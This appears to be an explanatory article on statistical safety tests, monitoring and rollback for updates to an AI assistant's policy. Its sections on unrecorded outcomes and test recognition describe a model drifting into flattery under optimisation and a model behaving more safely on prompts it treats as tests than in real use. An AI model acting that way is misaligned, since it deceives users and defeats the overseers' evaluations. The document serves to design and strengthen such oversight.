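Average safety can improve while a minority of users become much less safe. Suppose 5% of users are teenagers, and the baseline policy responds harmfully to 2% of prompts from teenagers and adults alike.

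| | Share of prompts | Baseline, harmful | Candidate, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 95% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Teenagers | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Overall | 100% | 2% | 1.825% |

On 4,000 prompts, with a margin of 0.005 and the same standard deviation as before (0.161), this candidate passes about 84% of the time. Passing is the correct result because its true overall rate is lower.

The operator can remedy this by making the harmless rate among teenagers a separate guardrail. The Seldonian methods allow this, and Giguere and colleagues give the example of limiting a classifier's false-positive rate among women to 20%. If the operator fixes one candidate policy in advance, they can test each group at the full error level.

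Checking safety for teenagers separately requires a larger sample. A random set of 4,000 prompts contains about 200 from teenagers. With a two-point margin for that group, a test on 200 prompts would almost always reject the harmful candidate, but it would pass a candidate as safe as the current policy only 54% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 400 prompts from teenagers. With a half-point margin, reaching 80% takes 6,400, so she would have to collect 128,000 prompts if she can't select them by age.

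A limit on the gap between groups, like the one Thomas and colleagues placed on predicted grades, restricts disparities but can still allow harm to rise in every group. A candidate that raises the harmful rate to 6% for both groups would pass, because the gap between them is zero. For a guardrail, the operator should compare each group's harmful rate under the candidate with its rate under the current policy.

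### When the worst cases get worse

Harms also differ in severity. Suppose graders score each response from 0 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic). Under the baseline, 2% of responses score 1 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.02. Under the candidate, one response in 1,000 scores 10 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.01. The candidate halves the average severity, but the users it harms suffer catastrophic harm.

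A limit on a quantile might not detect this. The candidate's 99.9% quantile, the severity that 99.9% of its responses do not exceed, is zero, while the baseline's is 1. A tail average can detect it because it takes the mean severity of the worst fraction q of responses. With q = 0.1%, the baseline scores 1 and the candidate 10. The choice of q matters, since at q = 1% both score 1.

The operator can bound a tail average with the same tools as any other average. For severity L and any cut-off c chosen before the test,

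tail average ≤ c + E[ max(L − c, 0) ] / q

so an upper bound on the expected excess over c gives an upper bound on the tail average. Dividing by q makes it expensive. Suppose she sets c = 1 and sees no response above it in n trials. The 95% upper limit on the rate of such responses is again about 3/n, and each can exceed the cut-off by at most 9. The tail average at q = 0.1% is then at most

1 + 9 × (3/n) / 0.001 = 1 + 27,000/n

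With 4,000 responses this is 7.75, which rules out very little. Reducing it to 2 takes 27,000 responses. By comparison, about 3,000 clean responses would certify that the 99.9% quantile is no higher than 1, but that certificate would not limit how severe the remaining one in 1,000 might be.

The safety test of Chittepu and colleagues would need both a tail limit and limits for individual groups to cover these cases.

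### When nobody recorded the outcome

Thomas and colleagues say in their preprint that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour the user never considered. For example, an assistant might start to flatter people, or sound more certain about medical doses than the evidence allows. If graders score only helpfulness and harmlessness, no test on those scores will protect against either behaviour.

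Optimisation can make this worse. If flattery raises the helpfulness marks, a search that maximises helpfulness will tend to find flattering candidates, and stricter guardrails on the recorded outcomes won't prevent this. Asking graders to report anything that troubles them, alongside the standard marks, can reveal some of these problems. The operator can then add guardrails against them for the next test.

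Limiting how much the policy changes also limits how much any outcome can worsen, whether or not it was recorded. Let d be the average share of probability that the candidate moves from one response to another. Any outcome that depends only on the prompt and response, and lies between 0 and 1, can fall by at most d on average. For example, if a candidate changes the response to one prompt in 100, the average of any such outcome can worsen by at most 0.01.

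The same limit applies to benefits, so a five-point gain in helpfulness requires d to be at least 5%. The guarantee then cannot limit unrecorded harm to less than five points. That is too weak to replace a guardrail, but it is a reason to prefer a candidate that achieves its gain with few changes.

### When the model can recognise a test

A language model may respond differently to the prompts in a private test than to real ones if the two differ noticeably, even without any intention to deceive. Test prompts may be shorter, lack any earlier conversation and resemble the prompts on which the developer trained the model to refuse.

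Suppose a candidate responds harmfully to 1% of the prompts it treats as tests and 4% of the others. It treats 90% of test prompts and 5% of real prompts as tests. Its harmful rate is then

- in the test: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%
- in use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 4% = 3.85%

If the baseline's rate is 2% in both settings, the candidate looks 0.7 percentage points safer but is actually 1.85 percentage points more harmful. A larger test would only make the operator more confident in the wrong figure. Importance weights don't help either, because they correct for known action probabilities, not for prompts missing from the test.

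She can check how distinguishable the two kinds of prompt are by training a classifier on equal numbers of each. If the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + d)/2, a model's harmful rate can differ between the two settings by at most d. Even an accuracy of 52% allows a difference of four percentage points, and guaranteeing a difference of at most half a point requires an accuracy of no more than 50.25%. The classifier she trains may not be the best possible one, so its accuracy may understate d.

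Random samples of recent traffic that include the full conversation and the app's instructions come closest to meeting this standard. They work well for a question-answering assistant. For a model that sends emails or runs programs, the operator has to simulate the consequences of its actions, and the model may detect from the simulation that it is being tested. If it does, the operator needs evidence from actual use, which means exposing some users to the candidate policy.

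### When small losses add up

If the operator releases ten versions, each allowed to lose half a percentage point of harmlessness against its predecessor, the harmful rate can rise from 2% to 7% even if every test gives the right answer.

Larger tests make it more likely that a slightly less safe version will pass. A version that is 0.3 points worse than its predecessor passes about 20% of the time on 4,000 prompts, because the allowance for error uses up most of the margin, and 80% of the time on 40,000 prompts. Ten such versions in a row would raise the harmful rate to 5%.

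False acceptances also accumulate. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have up to a 40% chance of producing at least one. When each accepted version becomes the baseline for the next, a single false acceptance lowers the safety standard for every later release.

Comparing every version with the original assistant limits the cumulative loss to half a point unless a test gives a wrong result, and a mistake in one release doesn't change the standard for the next. InvEvolve combines this comparison with a second test, so each new policy must be safe relative to a reference and better than the previous champion by a set amount.

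Certifying new versions against a fixed reference becomes harder once earlier releases have used some of the margin. If the current version is 0.4 points worse than the original, certifying a successor as good as the current one takes about 160,000 prompts instead of 6,400. The operator must also keep the original running, and a reference that was acceptable three years ago may be a poor standard for today's prompts.

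To limit false acceptances, she can set an error budget for the whole series. Dividing 5% among ten tests gives each an error level of 0.5%, which takes about 1.9 times as much data per test. If she doesn't know how many tests there will be, she can give test number i a level of

α / ( i(i + 1) )

These levels add up to at most α, however long the series lasts. The tenth test is run at 0.045% and needs about 2.8 times as much data as a test at 5%. Testing a candidate uses up part of α even if the candidate is rejected.

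Collecting fresh prompts for every test is expensive, so SPIN, like Daedalus, reuses its test data across updates. Chandak and colleagues argue that the resulting error is small compared with the error from wrongly assuming that nothing changes. Their experiments don't measure this error separately, and SPIN's violation rates were slightly above 5% in some cases.

Engineers can safely reuse a test set, with a statistical correction, if they learn only whether each version passed. The first candidate can't depend on the test data, and the second can depend on them only through one pass-or-fail result. There are therefore at most two possible second candidates, four possible third candidates, and so on. Ten tests involve at most 1,023 possible candidates, and a Bonferroni correction for that number accounts for any way the engineers use the results.

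The table gives the number of paired prompts needed for ten releases, assuming that every version is exactly as safe as the original, each has an 80% chance of passing, and the bounds are based on a normal distribution.

| Rule | Largest total loss if no test errs | Chance of any false acceptance, independent tests | Prompts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the predecessor, margin 0.5 points, 5% each | 5 points | up to 40% | 64,000 |
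| Against the predecessor, margin 0.05 points, 5% each | 0.5 points | up to 40% | 6.4 million |
| Against the original, margin 0.5 points, 5% each | 0.5 points | up to 40% | 64,000 |
| Against the original, margin 0.5 points, 0.5% each | 0.5 points | up to 5% | 121,000 |
| Against the original, one reused set, pass or fail only | 0.5 points | up to 5%, even though the tests are dependent | 23,000 |

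Dividing the margin among releases takes far more prompts than keeping a fixed reference. Reusing one set of prompts takes the fewest, but it depends on strict secrecy, and a normal bound is less reliable at such a small error level. The prompts also become outdated, so an operator who relies on them for three years is assuming that her users haven't changed.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) avoids repeated testing by certifying a region of a model's parameters in advance. If an algorithm proposes an update outside the region, the method moves it back inside. In two small grid worlds, this preserved safety on the original task, while ordinary ways of discouraging change did not. The certificate holds only for situations like those in the demonstration data, and the region may exclude the best new policies.

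### Monitoring and rollback

All of these tests rely on data from before release. To detect a failure afterwards, the operator can grade a random sample of the candidate's real responses and return to the baseline if they are too harmful. She should leave a small share of users on the baseline throughout so that she can tell whether a rise in harm comes from the new policy or from a change in traffic.

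Monitoring detects large failures much faster than small ones. Suppose the assistant answers a million prompts a month, the baseline's harmful rate is 2%, and graders mark 100 responses a day from each version. The table shows how long monitoring must run to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise with a single test at the 5% significance level.

| True harmful rate of the new version | Responses needed from each version | Days | Extra harmful responses by then |
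|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 900 | 9 | 6,000 |
| 2.5% | 10,900 | 109 | 18,000 |

The smaller violation does more total damage, because a violation with half the excess harm takes about four times as long to detect. Grading more responses shortens the detection time for both.

If the operator checks the results every day, she also needs to correct for repeated testing, or chance will eventually trigger a false alarm. She can accept a higher error level after release than before it, since a false alarm only causes a temporary return to the baseline. Starting with a small share of traffic reduces the harm done before detection, but doesn't shorten the wait unless she grades just as many responses.

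Rollback also requires a baseline that still works. If users have found new ways around the baseline's refusals, returning to it may not restore the old level of safety. Rollback doesn't help people the candidate has already harmed, so to prevent severe and irreversible injuries, the operator has to rely on tests before release and on blocking dangerous actions as they occur.
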